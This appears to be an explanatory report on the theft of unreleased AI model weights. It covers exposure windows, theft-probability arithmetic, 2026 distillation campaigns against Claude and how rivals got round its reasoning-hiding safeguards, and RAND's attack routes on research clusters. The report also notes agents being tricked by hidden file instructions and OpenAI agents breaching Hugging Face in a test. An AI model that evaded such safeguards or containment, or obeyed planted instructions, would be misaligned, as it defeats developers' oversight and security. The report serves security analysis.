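A thief who copied many checkpoints could also study how the developer made N+1. Researchers already study open models this way. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of several models to study the order in which abilities appear. If N+1's mathematics scores jumped between two checkpoints, a rival might infer that the developer had changed the training data at that point, and try something similar.

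A single file can give a thief some clues about how a model was trained. According to *FastPersist*, a full checkpoint includes the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the weights are at each point in the run. *WARP* (2026) used only a model's weights to estimate the mixture of data it was trained on, although the tests included models as small as GPT-2 Small, which is thousands of times smaller than N+1.

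*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, a method that uses a series of checkpoints to measure how much a particular training example affected a model's answer to a test question. At each checkpoint, TracIn calculates how the example would change the weights and whether that change would improve the answer, then adds up the results. The researcher has to supply the example, so the method cannot recover unknown training data. It also scores text that was never in the training set, so a high score would not prove that N+1's developer had used that text.

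Researchers who learn from open checkpoints usually have much more to work with. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the release of checkpoints from every major stage, along with the data mixtures, training settings and code. Someone with only N+1's checkpoints could see when the model improved but would often have to guess why. To test those guesses, they would have to do their own training runs, unless they had also stolen the developer's code and experiment records.

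## How long a model exists before the public can use it

The exposure window is the period when thieves could take a model that the public cannot yet use. It covers both half-trained checkpoints and finished models that staff use every day. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. A more exact figure depends on which events mark the start and end of the window, and that choice can change the figure severalfold.

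### When the window opens and closes

Suppose the developer of N+1 finishes pretraining on 1 January and post-training on 1 July. It gives selected partners access on 1 September and releases the model to the public on the following 1 January.

| | Window closes at restricted release | Window closes at public release |
|---|---|---|
| Window opens at the end of pretraining | 8 months | 12 months |
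| Window opens at the end of training | 2 months | 6 months |

The developer could truthfully describe this as a two-month window, and a critic could truthfully describe it as a year.

It makes most sense to measure the window for theft from the first checkpoint worth stealing, and which checkpoint that is depends on the thief. A state that can enlist an AI company would already want the base model, so it has 12 months to steal N+1. For a criminal group, the window starts late in reinforcement learning, when the model can carry out long tasks.

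A restricted release usually does not close the window, because a thief outside the few organisations allowed to use the model has as much reason as before to take the weights. Public release is a better end point, although it may close the window for some abilities and not others. If the model is never released, the window stays open until the developer deletes every copy, though the weights would lose much of their value sooner, once public models caught up.

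### Dates for four models

Developers rarely announce when they finished training a model. Three of the four windows below therefore start on the earliest date the model is known to have existed or been in use, and the true windows are longer.

| Model | Opening date | First access outside the company's own products | Public release | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
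| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, start of internal use | 7 April 2026, selected partners | None, but the newer Fable 5 followed on 9 June | 6 weeks to restricted release, 15 weeks to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026, first test results announced | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | 15 July 2026, end of the period covered by the report that disclosed it | None | None planned as of August | Nearly 5 months by early December, with no end date |

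When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the company disclosed that training had ended the previous August and that it had spent the time since on safety work and testing. Microsoft then confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running an early version for five weeks, so some people had used GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it.

Mythos Preview's weights existed before 24 February, because Anthropic reviewed the model before letting staff use it widely. The *System Card* for Mythos Preview (2026) describes this review, the company's first of its kind, as 24 hours of checks on whether the model might damage Anthropic's internal systems. The partners who got access in April maintain important software, and their terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

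Fable 5, which became available to the public on 9 June, was a new model rather than Mythos Preview with filters. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as turning software flaws into working attacks. But when Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to the older, weaker Opus 4.8. The release therefore gave the public a model at least comparable to Mythos Preview for ordinary programming, but still no access to Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

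OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra longer before release than it first intended. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached this level and that the company had delayed parts of its development and release over several weeks. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went to a limited set of organisations two days later, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small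 group of testers would get the strongest hacking features, so the public still could not use those features after the launch.

### How far internal models are ahead

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August, in a risk report that also described a Model 1, roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. The company considered this a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview had been, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

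Two measures in the risk report suggest different gaps between Model 2 and Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and equates this lead with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a full set of general skills. That would fit both results. Oddly, though, the older Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5 on the researcher test, scoring 54.8%.

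The company itself may not know how large the gap is. Axios quoted the company's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

By November the gap appeared to be larger. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These sources are anonymous, and some want development to slow down or stop, but published results support their judgement. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Comparing these results with what public products can do is not quite fair, because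 a research team can give a model expert direction and far more computing than a customer would pay for.

Mills also reported a debate at both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) had anticipated a commercial motive for doing so, since a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to sell the same help to competitors. If developers act on that motive, or on the safety worries their staff described, more models will, like Model 2, have no planned public release.

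### Adding up the chance of theft

A longer window gives thieves more time. The simplest way to estimate how much this matters is to assume that the chance of theft is the same every month. If that chance is *p*, the chance that N+1 survives one month is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it survives *n* months is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that someone steals it at some point is whatever remains:

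chance of theft within *n* months = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a monthly chance of 1%, the result for six months is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%.

| Assumed monthly chance | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 26.5% | 46.0% |

The monthly figures are assumptions, because there are no confirmed thefts of a leading developer's unreleased weights from which to calculate a rate. The relationship between the figures is more useful than any one of them. When the chances are small, doubling the window roughly doubles the risk, and halving the monthly chance offsets the increase. A developer with a 0.5% monthly chance of theft could hold N+1 for a year at about the same risk as a developer with a 1% monthly chance that held it for six months.

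The formula covers one model, but a developer may have several. If N+1's developer had three unreleased models, each with an independent 1% monthly chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one within six months would be 16.5%. The models would probably be on connected systems, though, so an intruder who reached one might reach all three. In that case, the chance of a theft would be closer to 5.9%, but the thief might take all three models.

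### Why the chance changes from month to month

Protection can improve during the window, as it did for Astra. OpenAI had already tightened its research systems after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might be critical, it added stronger protection and encryption for the weights and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI had yet to move many of those tasks to more secure environments, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also changed its networks so that one compromised task or service alone could not open a path to the internet. OpenAI mainly wanted to contain its own models, but the same barrier should hinder a thief trying to send weights out.

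OpenAI strengthened Astra's protection after tests had shown how capable the model was, and it could not have run those tests before the weights existed. A developer can shorten this early period of weaker protection by treating every large model as if it were dangerous, but this spends time and money on models that turn out to be harmless.

The number of people and machines that handle the weights also changes before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted use before Astra models became more widely available to staff as coding agents. By April, Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. Heavy use and preparation for a public launch both require more servers that hold the weights. The monthly chance of theft could therefore rise shortly before the public can use the model.

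An announcement may also attract attackers. Before August, few people outside Anthropic would have known to look for Model 2. After the disclosure, any intelligence service could learn that the model existed, that staff relied on it and that nobody outside could buy access. This drawback of transparency is probably modest, since a capable service would assume that leading developers have unreleased models.

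The formula also wrongly assumes that the months are independent of each other. An intruder may have entered the developer's network before N+1 existed and gone unnoticed since. They could try to copy the weights as soon as they were worth having, and in that case a two-month window would be little safer than a twelve-month one.

To allow for changing conditions, one can multiply together the chances of surviving each month. Suppose N+1 has a 3% monthly chance of theft for two months, until its developer tightens security, and 0.5% for the next four:

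1 − (0.97² × 0.995⁴) = 7.8%

Most of this risk comes from the first two months. If the developer released N+1 after those two months, there would still be a 5.9% chance that someone had already stolen it. With the stronger security in place from the start, the developer could hold the model for all six months at a 3.0% risk. On these assumptions, securing the weights early reduces the risk of theft more than releasing the model early.

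### Longer testing and a longer window

Developers hold models back mainly to prevent misuse by customers, and the recent delays seem to have helped. Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to design safeguards for later public models. Two months later it released Fable 5 with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Based on internal and external tests, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the company's previous model. Some of that improvement came from new training techniques rather than the delay.

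The time before a model's public release can also help people who will never use the model. Delaney and Acharya call this period an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms can use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Mythos Preview's restricted release was an attempt to provide such a buffer. A thief who took the weights during those weeks would have had the same abilities as the security firms while many of the flaws were still unfixed.

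The work that makes a model safe to sell does little to protect it from theft. Filters stay on the developer's servers, and a thief can train refusals away. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A delay reduces the risk of theft only if the developer also uses it to secure the weights, as OpenAI did with Astra. Postponing training, as Anthropic did with its next model in November 2026, delays the start of the period when a model exists but is unreleased. Pausing releases, as Anthropic did at about the same time, lengthens that period for models already in it.

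Suppose N+1's developer is deciding whether to release after two months or to spend four more months on safeguards. If the chance of theft is 1% a month, waiting raises the chance of theft before release from 2.0% to 5.9%. The developer must weigh those 3.9 percentage points against the harm customers could do if the safeguards were weaker. For a model that could help many people carry out serious attacks, misuse after a premature release is close to certain, so waiting would usually be the better choice. The answer could change if security were poor and the likely thief were a hostile state. At 5% a month, the same wait would add almost 17 points.

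This comparison still makes early release look better than it is, because a public model's weights remain secret and can be stolen. The monthly chance of theft may be higher after release, when the developer runs the model on more machines. Release changes how much the theft adds to what the thief could already do. Before release, the thief gains abilities that the public does not have, while afterwards the thief gains a copy that has no filters, monitoring or risk of a ban and can be trained further.

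For some abilities, that difference is still very large. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work. Fable 5's filters are meant to deny that help to the public. A thief interested in weapons would therefore have gained almost as much from stealing the weights the day after Fable 5's release as the day before. A company that wanted a good programming assistant would have gained much less from stealing them after the release, because it could have opened an account instead.

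Releasing a model also doesn't end the risk, because the developer usually goes on to build another. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use from February and released Fable 5 in June, and by mid-July its staff were using Model 2. If N+1's developer released every model after two months but always had a stronger one in progress, it would have an unreleased model that could be stolen all year. If the chance of theft were 1% a month, its chance of losing at least one model in a year would be 11.4%, the same as if it had kept a single model unreleased for 12 months. Faster releases would not lower that figure, but a stolen model would be less far ahead of the public one.

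## Why an unreleased model can be worth more to a thief than a released one

A thief's gain from a stolen model depends on what the thief could have had without stealing it. A rival company can get many of the abilities of N, the released model, by distilling it, but it cannot distil the unreleased N+1 because it has no access to that model's outputs. N+1's weights may therefore be worth far more to the rival than N's, even if N+1 is only somewhat better.

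### The argument

Distillation needs many outputs. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them improves on tests of high-risk skills (coding, hacking and biology), according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The largest real campaign collected thousands of times that many transcripts.

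A customer can get 10,000 answers from the released model, N, but nobody outside the company can get any from its unreleased successor, N+1. A rival that wants a model as good as N+1 therefore has to develop one itself, wait for the developer to release N+1 and then distil it, or steal the weights.

Matching N+1 takes money and chips. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion, and that American export controls aim to keep the necessary hardware from US adversaries. Waiting for the model's release costs little but keeps the rival behind. They concluded that an adversary who wanted to lead rather than follow closely would have to steal internal models "hot off the GPU racks". A model stolen after its release would already be months old.

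If this argument is right, N+1's weights have extra value because outsiders cannot distil the model. This extra value, the distillation premium, disappears once N+1 has been public for long enough.

### Calculating the premium

The value of a theft is the ability the thief gains over their best alternative, added up over the months that the advantage lasts. If S is the stolen model's ability and Aₜ is the ability of the best model the thief could otherwise use in month *t*, then:

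value = (S − A₁) + (S − A₂) + (S − A₃) + …, stopping when A reaches S

If the gap closes at a steady rate, this sum is roughly the area of a triangle:

value ≈ ½ × starting gap × months until the gap closes

As a hypothetical example, suppose that N scores 100 points on some index of ability and N+1 scores 120. The rival can get within 10 points of a public model by distilling it, so its best model scores 90. The rival's own research adds 5 points a month.

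| What the rival steals | Starting gap | Months until the gap closes | Value in point-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| N+1, while it is unreleased | 30 | 6 | 90 |
| N+1, once it is public and the rival has distilled it | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The distillation premium is 90 − 10, or 80 point-months. N+1 scores only 20% higher than N, but stealing it is worth nine times as much, because a gap that starts three times as large also takes three times as long to close. The value therefore grows with the square of the gap, which makes it sensitive to even small errors in estimating the gap. If the gap were 20 points instead of 30, stealing N+1 would be worth 40 point-months, less than half as much.

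The best alternative depends on the thief. It is an account with N for a company that only wants a programming assistant, but it might be an open model for a weapons programme that N's filters would block. The formula also treats every point as equally valuable, which is wrong for an ability such as finding unknown software flaws, where most of the benefit goes to whoever has it first. The thief must also subtract the cost of stealing the weights and running them.

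### What rivals took from public models in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes distillation by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five.

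| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | How the company used Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with requests from selected users of coding tools |
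| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned reasoning to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them Alibaba's. The counts cover different periods, though, and DeepSeek's average daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

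The companies usually reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards or API keys. Some proxy operators also save and sell their customers' conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors, while MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company. A market for transcripts can only develop around a model that many people use, so a rival could not buy N+1's transcripts this way.

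Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants governments to act against distillation, but other sources support the general picture. OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025, Google has published a threat tracker on it, and the US agencies' warning in September covered more than Claude. The exchange totals reflect the companies' effort better than their gains. During ten days in June, for example, Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected.

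### How much distillation can copy

Anthropic's experiments suggest that campaigns of this size could help a rival a great deal. The company found that distillation significantly improved models at coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The improvement also spread to other subjects, so a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contained little about either. Anthropic attributes this to the distilled model picking up general reasoning ability, which affects nearly every task. Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled models.

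If distillation works this well, a rival has less reason to steal the released model N and loses more by being unable to access the outputs of the unreleased N+1. Evidence that distillation is effective therefore supports the idea that unreleased models are worth more to a thief.

But a distilled model is only a partial copy. Each transcript records how the original handled one request, so the rival learns most about the kinds of task it thought to include. The rival also needs a base model good enough to learn from the answers. A thief who takes the weights gets everything the model can do.

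The developer can also withhold some of the most dangerous material. Before it released GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's top public model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It turned to another American company's leading model and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A thief who wanted Fable's hacking skills would have had more reason to take its weights than one who wanted its programming ability.

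Someone who has the weights can generate as many outputs as their chips allow, complete with the full reasoning. They can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which gives a student model more information than the chosen text alone. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls stealing a model and then distilling it "take and transfer". It argues that Chinese developers could use this to get around export controls on chips, because the smaller student models would need less computing power to run. DeepSeek has already transferred reasoning abilities from its own R1 model to smaller models.

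### Making outputs harder to learn from

The distillers put much of their effort into obtaining Claude's reasoning, because a student model can learn more from a full solution than from the answer alone. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of this reasoning instead of the original.

ai.rud.is describes another defence, for the comments that Claude writes between actions such as running a program. When a comment is between 50 and 500 tokens long, a small model called Haiku 4.5 replaces it with a shorter paraphrase. Mowshowitz points out that honest customers pay for this as well, because they see less of what the model is doing.

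Anthropic tested the defences by training base models on transcripts from its own products, as a distiller would, and measuring how much the models improved. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. As of mid-July, the full set of defences applied only to Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

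Several companies got around the safeguards on Claude's reasoning. Claude's API returns a reference to the original reasoning, which the system can look up when the user sends the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn these references back into full reasoning in a new session. Another company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, but that company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

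Anthropic has since added more obstacles. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains that Fable 5's filters also reroute to Opus 4.8 any requests that look like distillation. Owners of accounts that show signs of reselling access may have to verify their identity.

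In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) described this as a drop in the number of reasoning tokens they extracted.

For a large distiller, even a 99% cut might not be enough. It would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, or 150 times Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack. The same cut would leave Xiaomi with 4,000, below the threshold. These comparisons are rough because the cut applies to reasoning, not whole exchanges, and a distiller might still learn something from answers without reasoning.

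### Why better defences could encourage theft

The August risk report acknowledged that closing the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities increases the incentive to steal its weights. ai.rud.is lists the measures involved: stricter checks on customers, limits on zero data retention (where the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests) and defences against distillation. Each makes it harder to use a model without safeguards through an account, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The report also predicted that theft would become harder to prevent because Anthropic is adding computing sites with uneven security and models are improving faster than defences.

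In the example, if N's defences became so good that the rival learned nothing from distilling N, the rival's best model would score 80 points instead of 90.

- Stealing N is worth ½ × 20 × 4 = 40 point-months, up from 10.
- Stealing N+1 is worth ½ × 40 × 8 = 160 point-months, up from 90.

N+1 is still the better target, but the value of stealing N has quadrupled, while the value of stealing N+1 has less than doubled. If nobody could distil any model, releasing N+1 would not help the rival catch up. The weights of N+1 would be worth as much to the rival just after release as just before, and the distillation premium would disappear. A developer that stops distillation therefore has to protect the weights of its public models almost as carefully as those of its internal ones.

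Whether distillers would turn to theft is less certain. Alibaba switched accounts and Zhipu switched models when Anthropic's defences got in their way, so they look for easier routes. But copying weights from a well-defended network takes different skills from buying access through a proxy. The companies most able to switch to theft are those that can get help from a state's hackers. Leaving distillation open to discourage theft would be a bad trade-off, since it would give every rival some of the model's abilities just to make theft less tempting to a few.

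### When release is close, or only partial

Suppose that N+1 goes on sale next week and the rival needs two months to distil it to 110 points. The gap falls from 30 points to 10 during those two months and closes two months later. Stealing N+1 now would be worth 20 × 2 + ½ × 10 × 2 = 50 point-months, compared with 90 if the developer had no plans to release it. The two months of distillation account for 40 of those 50 point-months, so if the rival needed only two weeks, the theft would be worth 20 point-months.

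During a restricted release, a distiller could try to obtain the model's outputs through a partner, but unusual traffic should be easier to notice with fewer customers. As of September, Anthropic had not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Still, a distiller would not need much traffic to reach Anthropic's threshold of 10,000 requests. The contractors who obtained an API key in April 2026 had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Over that period, 10,000 requests is about one every two minutes, slower than the average account in Alibaba's campaign at its peak. Mowshowitz wrote that his biggest worry by far would be that someone had used this access for distillation, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

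A model with no outside users can be exposed in the same way. Delaney and Acharya mention a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. The claim that outsiders get no outputs from N+1 is therefore true only while the developer controls every account and key.

### Copies at second hand, and open models

A developer may use an internal model to train one that it sells. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using Mythos Preview to generate data while few outsiders had access to it. Suppose N+1's developer trains a new public model on N+1's outputs, and the new model scores 110 points. The rival could distil the new model and reach 100. Stealing N+1 would then be worth ½ × 20 × 4 = 40 point-months, down from 90, even though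 the rival never saw N+1's outputs.

The developer can partly control what it gives away this way. It could train the public model on N+1's programming work but leave out anything about hacking. The rival would then catch up in programming, but N+1's hacking skills would be as valuable to steal as before.

Open models can lower the value of theft more sharply, because a rival can download them and continue their training. If someone published an open model that scored 110, stealing N+1 would be worth only 10 point-months. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers think China's use of open models is narrowing its gap with the United States. According to the ai.rud.is article, GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, a rival would have little reason to steal Mythos 5.

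That is one person's judgement. Cognition's results with SWE-2 showed that a model built on open weights can match a frontier model at one task and be far behind at another, so a thief would have to compare N+1 with open models on the work they wanted it for.

Anthropic has accused some developers of strong open models, including Moonshot, of distilling Claude. If the new defences slow them down, open models could fall further behind, and stealing N+1 would become more valuable again.

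### An internal model that helps with AI research

Anthropic's Model 2 was barely ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general index, but far ahead on its test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2, even though a thief would gain little over Mythos 5 as measured by the general index.

The basic formula misses much of the harm because it covers only the time until the rival would have caught up with the stolen model on its own. A model that is good at AI research can also help the rival build better models. Suppose that the stolen N+1 speeds up the rival's progress from 5 points a month to 6. After six months, the rival reaches 126 points instead of the 120 it would have reached without the theft. If it keeps this 6-point advantage for another year, it gains 72 point-months on top of the original 90.

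Delaney and Acharya consider this the most serious possibility. They argue that if China stole a model that could automate AI research, its energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale might let it overtake the United States. The gain would depend on the thief's computing power, because AI research involves running many experiments. A thief with few spare chips might get many ideas from N+1 but be unable to test most of them.

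### Whether internal models are the main target

American policymakers have given much attention to the copying of public models. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, describes both in a commentary and questions whether distillation is theft.

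Delaney (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) and Acharya expect internal models to be the first to acquire dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons design, and argue that adversaries most want to steal these models. The Cipher Brief's article likewise calls the theft of internal models "the real risk" to American interests. It cites experts who, after DeepSeek's success, put Chinese AI only 7 to 10 months behind. If American developers' internal models were six months ahead of their public ones, stealing one would move a Chinese developer forward by 13 to 16 months.

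There is also a good case that the premium on an unreleased model is small and short-lived. A rival can distill each new release without breaking into the developer's network. The size of the 2026 distillation campaigns suggests that Chinese companies found public models well worth copying. Internal models can lose their lead quickly, as Mythos Preview did in ordinary programming when Fable 5 came out.

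A thief may also need time to get the stolen model working. If this takes the rival two months, the value of stealing N+1 falls from 90 point-months to 40, because the rival's own model will have reached 100 points by then. Stealing N would be worth nothing, because the rival's own model would have matched it by then. Delay makes theft less valuable, but it gives the rival a stronger reason to prefer the most advanced model available.

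The objections are most persuasive for a thief who wants a good general-purpose model, because an open model or distillation can provide most of that at much lower risk. The objections are less persuasive for a state that wants help with hacking or AI research and could run N+1 soon after stealing it. Such a state may not get that help by waiting for a release, because filters can keep hacking help out of a public model's outputs and the developer may never sell its best research model.

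The premium would also last much longer if the thief could steal repeatedly. An intruder who stayed inside the developer's network could copy each new model as it appeared. If this kept the rival 30 points ahead of its best alternative for a year, the thefts would be worth 30 × 12 = 360 point-months, four times as much as stealing N+1 once.

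## How internal research systems expose a model to theft

An intruder who wanted to copy each new model as it appeared would need lasting access to the systems where the developer trains and tests its models. These usually form a research cluster, a large group of linked computers on which staff run experiments. The cluster has different weaknesses from the servers that run N for paying customers, and some advantages over them.

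### A customer service and a research cluster

The developer in the example might run the two systems like this:

| | Servers that run N for customers | Research cluster that holds N+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends requests | Millions of strangers | Staff, their AI agents and a few outside testers |
| Who can reach the weights | A small operations team | Many researchers and engineers, and the programs they run |
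| Copies of the weights | Many, all alike | Checkpoints, variants and experiments, in several places |
| Changes to code | Reviewed releases | New experimental code every day |
| Outside connections | The internet, cloud providers, payment and support companies | Cloud providers, contractors, evaluators, imported research software |
| Logs | Requests and accounts, with a fairly steady flow of data | Logins, jobs and file copies, with no steady pattern |

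The main weakness of the research cluster is that people there need direct access to the weights. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can keep the weights behind software that only takes requests and returns answers. That is enough for N's customers and for staff who use N+1 as a coding assistant, but not for a researcher who wants to merge two checkpoints, edit the weights or find out why a training run failed.

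Researchers also make copies all the time. N's servers all do the same job, so a copy in an unexpected place stands out, even though they may hold more copies in total. On the research cluster, a 2-terabyte transfer at midnight may just be someone starting an experiment. RAND counts less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route, because a thief who finds one can avoid the protection around the original. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and considers this a prerequisite for many other controls.

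Research code often changes before anyone has checked it for security, and much of it depends on software from outside the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A team that put off software updates to avoid interrupting a two-month training run could be vulnerable for most of that time.

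Some of the cluster's users are AI agents. Anthropic's February risk report describes Opus 4.6 working on research, model training and security, both with and without a human operator. An agent that starts training jobs for a researcher needs much of the researcher's access. An attacker who tricked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a file it reads, might be able to use that access without stealing a password. Agents also make logs longer and harder to interpret, since one agent can run thousands of commands in a day. Anthropic automatically reviews how its staff use Claude Code, its programming agent, and monitors proposed changes to the company's code.

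In other respects the internal setting is safer. Strangers cannot send requests to N+1, so they cannot distil it or search for inputs that make its servers run hostile code. They also know less about it, including its name, where the developer keeps it and who works on it. This secrecy would slow a criminal group more than an intelligence service, which could learn a lot from job titles and a few stolen emails.

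A more lasting advantage is that N+1 has no customers. RAND assumed that a frontier model usually has to be available online around the clock, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. N+1's developer could cut the model's cluster off from the internet, or shut it down for a day to investigate a suspicious login, without interrupting service for anyone outside the company. Whether it does so depends on how much delay its researchers will tolerate.

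### The routes an attacker could take

RAND's 38 ways to attack model weights fall into nine groups.

| Group | Routes | An example for N+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw to take control of a researcher's computer |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Defeating the login or encryption system itself |
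| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten checkpoint on a poorly protected server |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable, or picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Entering a data centre, or planting a device in one |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with a product before the developer installs it |
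| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee, or getting a spy hired |

RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real organisations. One of its examples is the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. The home computers of N+1's researchers could give attackers a similar way in.

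RAND also asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. The experts judged eight routes likely to be out of reach for hobbyists, criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for leading state hackers. A company that plans its defences around criminals may never have considered those eight. The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks, but their views varied much more on spies, break-ins and compromised suppliers, which academic researchers seldom study. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

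Two of the five AI-specific routes, distillation and a related technique called model extraction, require sending the model many requests, so they matter less for N+1's cluster, which has no outside users, than for N's public service. Forgotten copies, imported software and insiders matter more. RAND warned that strength against one group of routes does not make up for weakness against another. A developer that spent its whole security budget on better login systems would still be vulnerable to theft if a contractor could walk out with a drive.

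### Controls on people, machines and networks

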